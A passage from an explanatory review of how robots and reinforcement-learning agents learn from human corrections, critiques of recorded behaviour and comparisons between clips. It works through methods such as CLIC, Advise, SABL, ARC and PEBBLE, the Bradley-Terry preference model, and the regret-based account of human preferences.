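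*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2025) instead changed what the policy learns from a correction. Its method, CLIC, treats the correction as evidence about a range of actions. In its simplest form, it accepts any action closer to the corrected action than to the original one. If the robot steered at 0.2 and the target is −0.3, the boundary is halfway, at −0.05, and anything further left is acceptable. A robot that now steers at −0.7 already satisfies the correction, so replaying the correction does no harm. Further corrections narrow the range of acceptable actions.

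The size of the error still matters. If the best steering value were 0.1, a boundary at −0.05 would rule it out. Li and colleagues therefore use a small error. With *e* = 0.1, the boundary would be at 0.15, which would still allow the best value.

CLIC succeeded 93 per cent of the time and D-COACH 39 per cent on four simulated tasks in which a simulated trainer gave directional corrections. Part of this gap comes from CLIC's more flexible policy, which can represent several good actions in the same state. With a simpler policy closer to D-COACH's, CLIC succeeded 65 per cent of the time.

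### Results on physical robots

These methods have also worked on real robots, in some cases within minutes:

| Study | Task | Teaching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2019) | Drive a Duckiebot along a road using its camera | 6 minutes | A good policy, with no success rate given |
| Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2019) | Push or follow an object with a three-joint arm, using an overhead camera | Up to 20 minutes | Good policies, with falling error in the following task |
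| López Bosque | Push a box to a mark with a KUKA industrial arm | 60 minutes, about 7,300 correction signals | About 80 per cent success after 35 minutes |
| López Bosque | Push a box round a corner and between two walls with the same type of arm | 40 minutes, about 3,400 correction signals | Success in every episode after the 37th |
| Li and colleagues | Catch a moving ball with a KUKA arm and hand | Separate corrections for the arm and the gripper | Caught within two attempts every time, and on the first attempt 40 per cent of the time |
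| Li and colleagues | Pour marbles from a bottle into a bowl with a KUKA arm | The teacher supplied exact actions at first, then directions from episode 16 | 90 per cent success by episode 41 |

The advantage of directions is clearest in ball catching, where the movement is too fast for a person to demonstrate easily by remote control, but the teacher can see when the hand closes too late.

The evidence has limits. An experienced teacher trained the Duckiebot, and none of the six results includes a comparison with another learning method on the same robot. The box-pushing policies received positions from a motion-capture system, so they did not have to interpret images. The thousands of signals came from holding a joystick, which produces one at each step, so they aren't comparable with the hundred separate presses in Minecraft.

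### Later methods, 2025 and 2026

Corrective COACH needs the trainer to give the direction of every change, which limits how many situations the trainer can cover. *CueLearner* (2025) describes a model that learns to predict the direction and size of the robot's error, so it can suggest corrections in situations the trainer has not judged.

*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended CLIC's ranges to diffusion policies, a common type of robot policy that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. The person corrects the robot by briefly taking control. For each step, the method accepts actions within a certain distance of the person's action. This distance grows with the gap between the person's action and the robot's, so the policy must follow small corrections more closely than large ones. Accepting a range of actions makes the policy less likely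 to copy the person's small errors.

None of these corrections helps a robot recognise what it is already doing well. CLIC learns nothing when the teacher is silent, and the paper suggests adding good-or-bad feedback to reinforce successful behaviour. *ORPA* (2026) combines corrections with this kind of feedback. After a failed attempt, a person can respond with "too left", "too high" or "good", or give a number for the size of the error. One small network encodes the response, and another combines it with the robot's current observation and planned action to adjust the movement, so the same "too left" can produce adjustments of different sizes at different stages of a task.

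## How are marks on recorded behaviour turned into training data?

A trainer who marks a recording can pause it at the exact action they want to judge, which removes the credit assignment problem. The trainer can also mark actions that the agent could have taken but didn't.

Recordings are especially useful when behaviour is too fast to judge live. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) asked people to teach a team of five soldiers to fight five enemies in the strategy game Wargus. Every 20 game cycles, each soldier chose which of the ten units on the map to attack, including those on its own side. Few people could rate or demonstrate five simultaneous choices at that speed, but anyone looking at a paused battle can see that a soldier should have helped finish off a wounded enemy.

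### Alternating critique and practice

The method of Judah and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. The agent fights a battle with its current policy. The user scrolls back and forth through the recording and marks any soldier's possible actions as good or bad. They can mark several actions in one state and none in another.
2. The agent practises by fighting ten more battles, mostly with its current policy and sometimes with a more random version of it. A programmed reward gives it points for damage and kills and takes points away for its own losses.
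3. The algorithm computes 11 new policies from all the marks and battles so far, each giving a different weight to the two kinds of data.
4. It tries out each new policy in several battles, keeps the one with the highest average reward and returns to the first step.

In the third step, each new policy is the one that maximises

J = λU − (1 − λ)L

Here U is an estimate of the reward the policy would earn, and L is a loss that measures how much the policy disagrees with the user's marks. The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 0 the agent learns only from the marks, and at 1 it learns only from the reward. The algorithm estimates U from old battles, without fighting new ones, and counts a battle more if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it than the policy that did.

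The researchers let the algorithm choose λ by trial because the best value varied widely with the user, the task and the quality of the marks. This partly protects against a careless user, since the agent can ignore marks that make it fight worse. But the method needs a programmed reward to compare the candidate values, and users in the study had to wait three to seven minutes while the agent practised. Most of the ten users still trained better policies than the reward alone produced.

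### Any acceptable action will do

Suppose the user marks one attack as good and leaves two equally good attacks unmarked. Treating the marked attack as the right answer and training the policy to copy it would require the policy to learn a distinction that doesn't exist.

Judah and colleagues instead assume that the user has a set of acceptable actions in mind for each state, and that the policy does well if it picks any of them. They call this any-label learning. The marks reveal only part of the set, so the algorithm needs a model of the user to fill in the rest. The model has three numbers:

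- ε₊ is the probability that an action marked good is not really acceptable.
- ε₋ is the probability that an action marked bad is acceptable after all.
- δ is the probability that an unmarked action is acceptable.

Write π(good) for the total probability that the policy gives to the actions marked good in a state, and π(bad) for the total it gives to those marked bad. The chance that the policy picks an acceptable action is then

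(1 − ε₊) π(good) + ε₋ π(bad) + δ [1 − π(good) − π(bad)]

The loss is minus the logarithm of this chance, added up over all the marked states. In their experiments the researchers assumed that users made no mistakes and that an unmarked action was as likely to be acceptable as not. With ε₊ = ε₋ = 0 and δ = 0.5, the chance becomes half of 1 + π(good) − π(bad). The half only adds a constant to the loss, so for each state they could use

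loss = −log [1 + π(good) − π(bad)]

The paper's simplified formula omits the minus sign that appears in the underlying theorem. Without that sign, reducing the loss would make the bad actions more likely.

Suppose a soldier attacks the target marked good with probability 0.2 and the target marked bad with probability 0.5, and the other eight targets share the remaining 0.3. The loss is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36. If training changes the first two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, the loss falls to −log 1.5 ≈ −0.41. Under the user model, the soldier's chance of choosing an acceptable target rises from 0.35 to 0.75.

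The loss also falls if the policy moves probability from the bad target to the unmarked ones. With 0.2 on the good target and 0.1 on the bad one, the loss is −log 1.1 ≈ −0.10. So a user who can see that an attack is wrong can teach the agent something without knowing what would be better.

Assuming that users never make mistakes is risky because one accidental mark can have a large effect on the policy. If the policy gives a good attack a probability of 0.99 and the user marks it bad by accident, the modelled chance of an acceptable choice is 0.005, and the loss, including the constant, is 5.3. With ε₋ = 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3.

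Because the method keeps every mark, early praise for a mediocre action still affects training after the agent has learned better ones, as in Deep TAMER and Deep COACH. But people marking recordings have less need to praise mediocre actions, because they can mark the better alternative straight away.

### Counting "right" and "wrong"

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, made the trainer's error rate central to the calculation. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" as a label on the action the agent has just taken. It assumes that the trainer knows the right answer but that each label is correct only with probability C. Write Δ for the number of "right" labels an action has received in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal is

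P = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

This is Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. If the trainer is right 80 per cent of the time, each "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. An action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones has odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. One more gives 0.80, and two fewer gives 0.06. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so 12 "right" and 10 "wrong" labels give the same 0.94 as two "right" labels alone.

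The formula treats each action separately, so several can be optimal at once. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that each state had only one optimal action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. If one of three actions has two "right" labels and the others have none, its probability of being optimal is 16 / (16 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.89. The agent multiplies each action's probability by its own estimate of how likely that action is to be the best, which it learns from a programmed reward.

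Treating feedback as labels helped most when the feedback was unreliable. The researchers used a simulated trainer on a small version of Pac-Man to compare Advise with an agent that added the same feedback to its reward. On a scale where 0 is the score of an agent without feedback and 1 is the best possible score, Advise reached 0.77 and the other agent 0.54 when every action received a correct label. When only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, Advise scored −0.01, so the feedback did almost no harm, while the other agent fell to −0.47. But the researchers had given Advise the true error rate, which nobody knows for a real person. If the algorithm underestimates C, the probability that a label is correct, it learns less from the feedback than it could. With C set to 0.55, two "right" labels raise the probability that the action is right only to 0.60.

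A larger problem is that the formula treats every label as independent evidence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Ten "right" labels from someone who misunderstands the game may be little better evidence than one, yet with C = 0.8 the formula gives odds of about a million to one that the action is right.

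Even so, the method worked with real people. Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded games of Pac-Man, which paused after each move. The algorithm assumed that they were right 70 per cent of the time. Agents then learned from the programmed reward and the volunteers' labels together, and the researchers averaged their scores over 1,000 games:

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
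|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The people did better than the simulated trainer because they approved of several ways to win, while the simulated trainer marked every departure from a single way as wrong. This supports the idea behind any-label learning.

Counting labels state by state works only if the agent returns to the same states, which a robot with a camera hardly ever does. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that learns from the labels to estimate whether an action is right in states nobody has labelled. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

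### What silence means

The volunteers who judged Pac-Man's moves gave no feedback on 30 per cent of them. Advise learns nothing from this silence, but an algorithm could if it accounted for whether a trainer usually stays silent after good moves or after bad ones.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied these habits with a simple game. A virtual dog stood in the middle of the screen while rats approached from the edges, and people taught it to run towards each rat. The feedback was live, but the dog made only one move every two seconds, so it was clear which move each response referred to. The researchers sorted the training sessions by whether people usually responded to correct and incorrect moves. They ran the game with volunteers, many of whom they had recruited through dog-training groups and a university, and with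 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog:

| Trainer's strategy | Usual response to a correct move | Usual response to an incorrect move | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
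| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

Suppose a reward-focused trainer misjudges one move in ten. They stay silent after 10 per cent of the moves they think are correct and 90 per cent of those they think are wrong. The probability of silence after a move that really is correct is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

and after an incorrect move it is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

If the agent initially puts the chance that a move was correct at 50 per cent, silence should lower that estimate to 18 per cent. With a punishment-focused trainer, silence would raise it to 82 per cent. With a balanced trainer, who is silent equally often after correct and incorrect moves, it would stay at 50 per cent.

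An algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) makes this calculation after every move, but someone has to specify the trainer's strategy. If it is set up for a punishment-focused trainer and the actual trainer is reward-focused, it treats silence after each mistake as approval. A second version, I-SABL, infers the strategy during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which move is correct in some situations, I-SABL can estimate how often the trainer stays silent after correct and incorrect moves there, and use those estimates to interpret silence elsewhere.

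In one study with volunteers, 53 per cent of the sessions with SABL produced a fully correct policy, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that averaged the feedback as numbers. This result supports treating feedback as right-or-wrong labels. It isn't evidence about silence, because the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, which makes it ignore silence. In another study, which does provide evidence about silence, I-SABL needed significantly fewer moves than SABL to learn the whole task (p = 0.01). The two did about equally well until three quarters of the policy was correct, presumably because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can identify the strategy.

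Most of the volunteers in that second study were reward-focused, so I-SABL could learn a lot from their silence. On Mechanical Turk, 86 per cent of the sessions were balanced, so interpreting silence would have helped less. The model also assumes that trainers never change strategy. If a reward-focused trainer stops praising actions that the agent has learned, the algorithm starts to treat that silence as disapproval.

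Cederborg and colleagues told half of their volunteers that silence would count as approval of Pac-Man's moves and the other half that it would count as criticism. Agents did better when the algorithm counted silence as approval, even with the volunteers who had been told the opposite. This suggests that people don't readily change what they mean by silence, but the result may be due more to the recordings than to the people. The recorded moves were much better than random ones, and labelling them all "good" also helped more than labelling them all "bad".

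### Marking stretches of a robot's movement

A robot may make 20 or more decisions a second, so marking them one at a time would take too long. The trainer can instead mark a whole stretch of movement, and the algorithm applies that mark to every decision in it.

In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) used such marks to improve a robot that had already learned from demonstrations. The robot finds the demonstrated situation closest to its present one and copies what the teacher did there. After watching an attempt, the teacher marks the parts that went badly. The algorithm traces each step in those parts to the example the robot copied, so the teacher doesn't need to know which example caused the trouble. From then on, the algorithm treats that example as farther from the robot's situation than it is. Suppose the closest example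 is 2 units away and the next closest is 3. If a bad mark doubles the first distance to 4, the robot will copy the other example next time.

Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) report in *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* that the robot came to succeed more often and work more efficiently than its teacher. But bad marks alone can only change which demonstrated action the robot copies, so the researchers also developed a version in which the teacher corrects the marked parts, which can produce actions that nobody demonstrated. This version worked as well as or better than giving the robot more demonstrations. They tested their methods in simulation and on a Segway robot.

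In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) used marked segments of behaviour to infer what the trainer wants. Their algorithm, ARC, shows the trainer a path, and the trainer divides it into good and bad segments. The robot then infers which reward functions would make the good steps optimal and the bad ones not. If it can infer the reward, it can plan in places the trainer has never judged.

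For a candidate reward function R, the algorithm calculates the action value Q of every action. It takes the probability that the trainer would call action *a* good in state *s* to be

P(good) = exp[αQ(s, a)] / Σ_b exp[αQ(s, b)]

and the probability of "bad" to be 1 minus this. The constant α, which is not a learning rate here, expresses how far the algorithm trusts the trainer.

Suppose a robot is placing a cup on a table and can move its hand left, ahead or right. It thinks the trainer wants the cup either on the left or on the right, with equal probability. Moving towards the side the trainer wants has an action value of 2, and each of the other two moves has a value of 0. With α = 1, the probability that the trainer calls a move to the left "good" is 0.79 if the trainer wants the cup on the left and 0.11 if the trainer wants it on the right. A "good" therefore raises the robot's probability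 for "left" from 0.5 to 0.88, and a "bad" lowers it to 0.19. The "good" changes the robot's belief more because it singles out one move, while the "bad" leaves two. Cui and Niekum likewise expected positive labels to be more informative in most tasks.

ARC also chooses which path to show. It samples reward functions that fit the labels so far and works out the best path for each. It then predicts how the trainer would label these paths and shows the one whose labels it expects to change its estimate of the reward function most. Each path is the best one for a single reward function, so the trainer can make sense of it more easily than a path whose steps were each chosen separately for their information value.

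The researchers tested ARC on simulated grids of 64 cells and on a simulated task of placing an object near two others. On the grids, an eight-step path needed only about two dividing points, so two marks produced eight labels. A rival method, which used labels of the best action in each of eight unconnected states, learned more per round at first, but ARC had nearly caught up after 12 rounds. ARC did better per unit of effort if marking a dividing point takes as much effort as choosing an action, though this comparison leaves out the time a person would spend watching the path.

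All the labels came from a program with access to the best action in every state, and a person might label differently. If a robot takes a wrong turn and then heads back, each step of the return may be optimal from where the robot is, but someone could easily mark the whole detour as bad. ARC would then treat heading back as a mistake. The researchers found that random errors made the learned policies worse and that a lower α reduced the damage, but mistakes of this kind aren't random. The method is also slow, because it has to solve the whole planning problem again for every reward function it tries.

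Marking a recording needs a screen on which the trainer can replay the movement and divide it. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, avoided this by letting the trainer divide the movement while it happens. Every step starts out labelled good. If the robot goes wrong in a way that is hard to fix, the trainer presses a button, and the steps that follow count as bad until the next press. If the problem is easy to fix, the trainer steers the robot instead. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded steps with the loss

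loss = −q log π(a | s)

where *q* is 1 for good steps and 0 for bad ones. For corrected steps, *q* is the ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps in the data. With 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, each correction counts nine times as much as an ordinary good step. Bad steps have no effect at all, so the robot learns nothing from them about what to avoid, but a wrong "bad" costs only some data. The method taught a physical robot arm to carry out tasks from camera images in less than an hour, starting from ten demonstrations.

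The trainer can also comment in a sentence. In *Active reward learning and iterative trajectory improvement from comparative language feedback* (2025), a person watches one movement and describes how a better one would differ. The robot uses the description to learn a reward.

### Critique or advice?

A trainer could tell the agent what to do next instead of judging what it did. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared these two ways of teaching. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents by voice, in random order. The agents had to find an injured person in a small maze and carry them to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak.

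One agent used policy shaping. People could criticise the agent in their own words, and software classified each remark as positive or negative. The other agent accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". It moved in the given direction at once, kept going that way for several steps, and did the same whenever it returned to those places, unless the person gave new advice. When they had no instructions to follow, both agents learned from the same programmed reward with the same algorithm.

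People found the advice agent less frustrating (p = 0.005), and they rated it as more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input and better at the task. It also earned more reward, finished in fewer steps and took less time to train. The number of remarks people made to each agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.26), so the advantage probably came from the effect of each remark.

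Part of the explanation is that "left" identifies the right move, while "bad" only rules one out. But the agents also responded differently. Advice had an immediate, visible effect and covered several steps, whereas a critique only shifted the probabilities for one action in one state, so the agent might repeat a move the person had just criticised. The software that classified the critiques was trained on film reviews, so it may have misclassified some of them. People said they were frustrated because they felt powerless, didn't understand the agent's choices, and found the instructions complicated and the responses slow. An agent that reacted visibly to criticism might have avoided some of this frustration.

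The critique in this experiment was also live, so people could judge only the move the agent had made. Judah and colleagues' system lets a user pause the recording and mark a different action as good, which gives the agent as much information as advice would. Their users still had a similar complaint. They were frustrated when, after some practice sessions, the agent fought badly and seemed to have ignored their marks.

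## How do comparisons between clips become a reward function?

The TurtleBot learned each behaviour in about 3,600 decisions, and its trainer could watch all of them. Training a large neural network by reinforcement learning often takes far more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play, which is too long for a person to keep pressing "good" and "bad".

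The researchers used a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict rewards that would explain people's judgements of a small sample of the agent's behaviour. The agent then practises on the predicted rewards without anyone watching. In the Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips, which is about five hours of video and less than 1 per cent of what each agent experienced. The researchers estimated that about this much labelling would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing $25.

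Unlike a TAMER trainer, the person doesn't have to think ahead, because a reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the predicted rewards over time.

### From choices to rewards

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
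3. The reward model learns from the answers collected so far.

These processes run in parallel, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which work fairly well with a changing reward, for this reason.

The person never gives a number, so the model has to work out rewards from choices. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is

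P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. If the predicted totals for two clips are 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

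People sometimes choose the wrong clip however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, with half of those going to each clip. The probability becomes

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71

The model learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the person chose the first clip and 1.23 if they chose the second. For a tie, it is the average of the two, 0.79. The algorithm discards any pair marked "can't tell". The 10 per cent assumption limits the loss from a mistaken choice. If the totals were 10 and 0 and the person picked the second clip by accident, the loss would be 10 without the assumption but only 3 with it.

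A person's choice between two clips doesn't show which moment decided it. If the winning clip contains a good stride and a stumble, training raises the predicted reward of both. The stumble's predicted reward comes down again only when other clips that contain stumbles lose their comparisons.

The choices also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no predicted choice, as long as the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. They also changed the tasks so that an attempt no longer ended when, for example, a simulated robot fell over, because an ending would have given the agent a hint about the goal. This also kept the zero point from affecting the agent's behavior. When an attempt can end early, adding a positive constant to every reward encourages the agent to keep going,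 and adding a negative one encourages it to stop.

### Which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of people's answers, and averaged their predictions to get the agent's reward. The program also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to ask people about. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, predicted the answer to each with every model, and kept the pairs for which the predictions differed most. If the models put the chance that the first clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a person's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three put it at 0.5, they all rate the clips about equally good, and the program skips the pair. The researchers called this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

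For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips of an untrained agent, collected at the start. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million steps. Comparisons had to continue because agents sometimes behaved bizarrely when their reward model had learned only from early clips.

### Behaviours without a programmed reward

On standard simulated-robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the programmed reward. Christiano and colleagues then tried three behaviours for which no such reward existed:

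| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backflips by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg | 900, in under an hour | Flipped, landed upright and repeated |
| Running on one leg by Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner | 800, in under an hour | Moved forward while standing on one leg |
| Staying level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it |

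The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves and presented videos as evidence, with no success rates. Still, a backflip is a good example of behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate with a one-legged robot or describe in a formula.

They also used a simulated trainer to test whether the method needed clips and comparisons. When the trainer compared single frames instead of clips, the simulated robots learned much less from the same number of answers. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so shortening the clips further would have saved little time. The researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to rise in proportion to clip length.

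To test comparisons against scores, Christiano and colleagues trained the model to predict each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better than scores for the simulated robots, even though a score contains more information. The researchers think this is because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where each reward had been reduced to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The scores in this test were exact, but the researchers found that people's scores were less consistent than their comparisons, which is another reason to ask for comparisons.

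### PEBBLE

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, early clips show an untrained agent flailing, so people have little basis for preferring one to another. The learning algorithm also discards the agent's experience after each update and has to collect more. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed both inefficiencies.

In PEBBLE, the agent explores before anyone answers a question. For its first 10,000 steps, it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

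reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest state in memory)

The agent gets a reward of −2.3 for a state at a distance of 0.1 and 0.7 for one at a distance of 2, so it learns to move in varied ways. The first clips the trainer sees then show movements that differ enough to be worth comparing.

After that, PEBBLE learns from stored experience using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can learn from steps taken under older policies. But the stored rewards go out of date. If an early reward model gave a lunge 0.8 and the latest one gives it −0.2, the agent would keep learning from the 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. When Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a four-legged walking task, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

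PEBBLE also chooses clip pairs differently, picking those whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50. This method and the older disagreement method both beat random choice on the four-legged task, but neither helped on two easier tasks.

With a simulated trainer, PEBBLE needed fewer answers than the earlier method to match training on the true reward. With human trainers, it taught Hopper to backflip using 50 comparisons, while the earlier method used 900. It also used 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave whichever front leg the trainer chose. The trainers were again the researchers, and no common measure shows whether the two methods' backflips were equally good.

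### Fewer questions for people, 2025 and 2026

Many later methods keep PEBBLE's basic loop and try to get more from each answer. *SENIOR* (2025) combines a new way of choosing pairs with exploration guided by the preferences collected so far, and its tests include four tasks on a physical robot. *PB$^2$* (2025) trains a population of agents that behave differently from one another so their clips are easier to tell apart. In simple navigation tasks, it works with only 4 to 20 questions. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough reward based on prior knowledge and uses the comparisons to learn how to correct it.

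*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a single demonstration to help estimate which steps in a clip led to its being preferred. Steps that resemble the demonstration get more of the credit. The method needs only 100 or 200 comparisons.

Other methods give some or all of the judging to a pretrained model. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that measures how well images match a written description. The model compares the easy pairs of clips and passes the uncertain ones to an oracle, a more reliable but more expensive judge. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this cut the number of questions to the oracle by up to 80 per cent while matching or beating earlier methods. The small model also learns from the oracle's answers, and some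 of that learning carries over to new tasks, so the total reduction across tasks reached 90 per cent.

In *SPEAR* (2026), a larger vision-language model makes all the comparisons. Such a model cannot always tell two clips apart, so the system submits only informative pairs that it predicts the model can distinguish. *MAPL* (2026) trains legged robots with separate preference models for speed, stability and smoothness, qualities that a single choice between clips would mix together.

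*Robometer* (2026) describes one reward model for many robots and tasks. Earlier models of this kind learned from successful demonstrations, with each frame labelled by task progress. Comparisons also let the model learn from failed attempts, which can serve as losing clips. The researchers make extra losing clips by rewinding videos, so that a robot seems to undo its work.

The savings are harder to judge for human trainers because most of these tests use simulated ones. Some simulated trainers have realistic faults. The one in *PB$^2$* answers at random when two clips are almost equally good, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) includes trainers who consistently give the wrong answer, which is useful once the system learns to reverse it. But simulated trainers usually prefer the clip with the higher total reward, as the Bradley-Terry formula above assumes, and real people may compare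 clips in another way.

### Do people add up rewards?

If a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, a clip of it taking two steps towards the goal and a clip of it taking two steps away both have a total reward of −2. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although almost anyone would choose the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible:

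regret = sum over the clip of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The stars mean that the values assume the best possible policy from then on. Regret is therefore minus the sum of the advantages under that policy. Each step towards the goal has a regret of 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, one point for the step and another for undoing it. The clips have total regrets of 0 and 4, and putting minus the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed reward gives the first clip a probability of

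exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(−4)] ≈ 0.98

The two theories can also favour different clips. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends just before the crash, while another shows a car avoiding a crash but getting scraped. The first has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has less regret.

COACH uses the advantage under the agent's current policy, whereas regret is measured against the best policy, so a given clip has the same regret whatever the agent did before. This makes regret closer to a right-or-wrong label that also measures the size of the mistake. Regret therefore cannot explain why feedback in the virtual-dog experiment depended on the dog's past behaviour.

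To test their theory, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van lost money with each move, gained $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. The rules made bad moves easy to spot but the best route hard to find. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on these answers. Summed reward reduced it to 0.62 and regret to 0.57. Regret predicted people's choices better, but neither predicted them very well. On average, summed reward gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.54, and regret about 0.57.

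The difference also affected what agents learned. With about 18 to 90 human answers, reward functions fitted with the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often than those fitted with the summed-reward formula. With about 180 answers or more, both formulas led to near-perfect driving every time. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward method. Without them, that method did worse than random driving.

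They also proved that the best policy can be recovered from unlimited comparisons if people judge by regret, but not always if people add up rewards. Take a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, since it gains 0.5 on average. A person who always picks the clip with the higher reward will put a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss. They would give exactly the same answers if the prize were 9, when the gamble would be a mistake. Someone judging by regret would favour gambling, win or lose, when the prize was 11, and the safe option when it was 9. (If people's answers are noisy, how often they choose each clip gives some information about the size of the prize.)

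### Can people judge regret?

To judge regret, a person has to know what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) argues that people often don't know this. It assumes instead that a person adds the reward in the clip to a rough estimate of the reward the agent will get afterwards under its current policy. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a similar sum, in which the second part is the value the person believes the clip's final state has.

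Both explain why people prefer the robot that is heading for the goal. They also allow a person's answer to depend on what that person thinks the agent can do.

How people compare clips may also depend on what researchers ask them. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they could see. Those instructions push people towards adding up rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of influence directly. People followed a chosen rule closely when the screen showed them each clip's regret or total reward, but a real system could not show these because the reward is unknown. Training people in a rule also worked, but not when they had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because that was too tiring. Changing only the wording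 of the question helped in some cases. The researchers suggest influencing people's answers to fit the algorithm, as well as fitting the algorithm to people.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people do judge by regret, most reward models have learned the advantage under the best policy, even if their designers call it a reward. This is because the two formulas have the same form, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Each formula adds up one number per step and compares the totals, so a model fitted to regret-based answers learns advantages where its designers expect rewards.

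In theory, using the advantage as a reward does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages, so an agent maximises the sum by taking the best action each time. The agent also learns faster than it would from the true reward, because it can tell immediately whether each action was a mistake. This may be why methods that assume people judge clips by their summed reward have worked so well.

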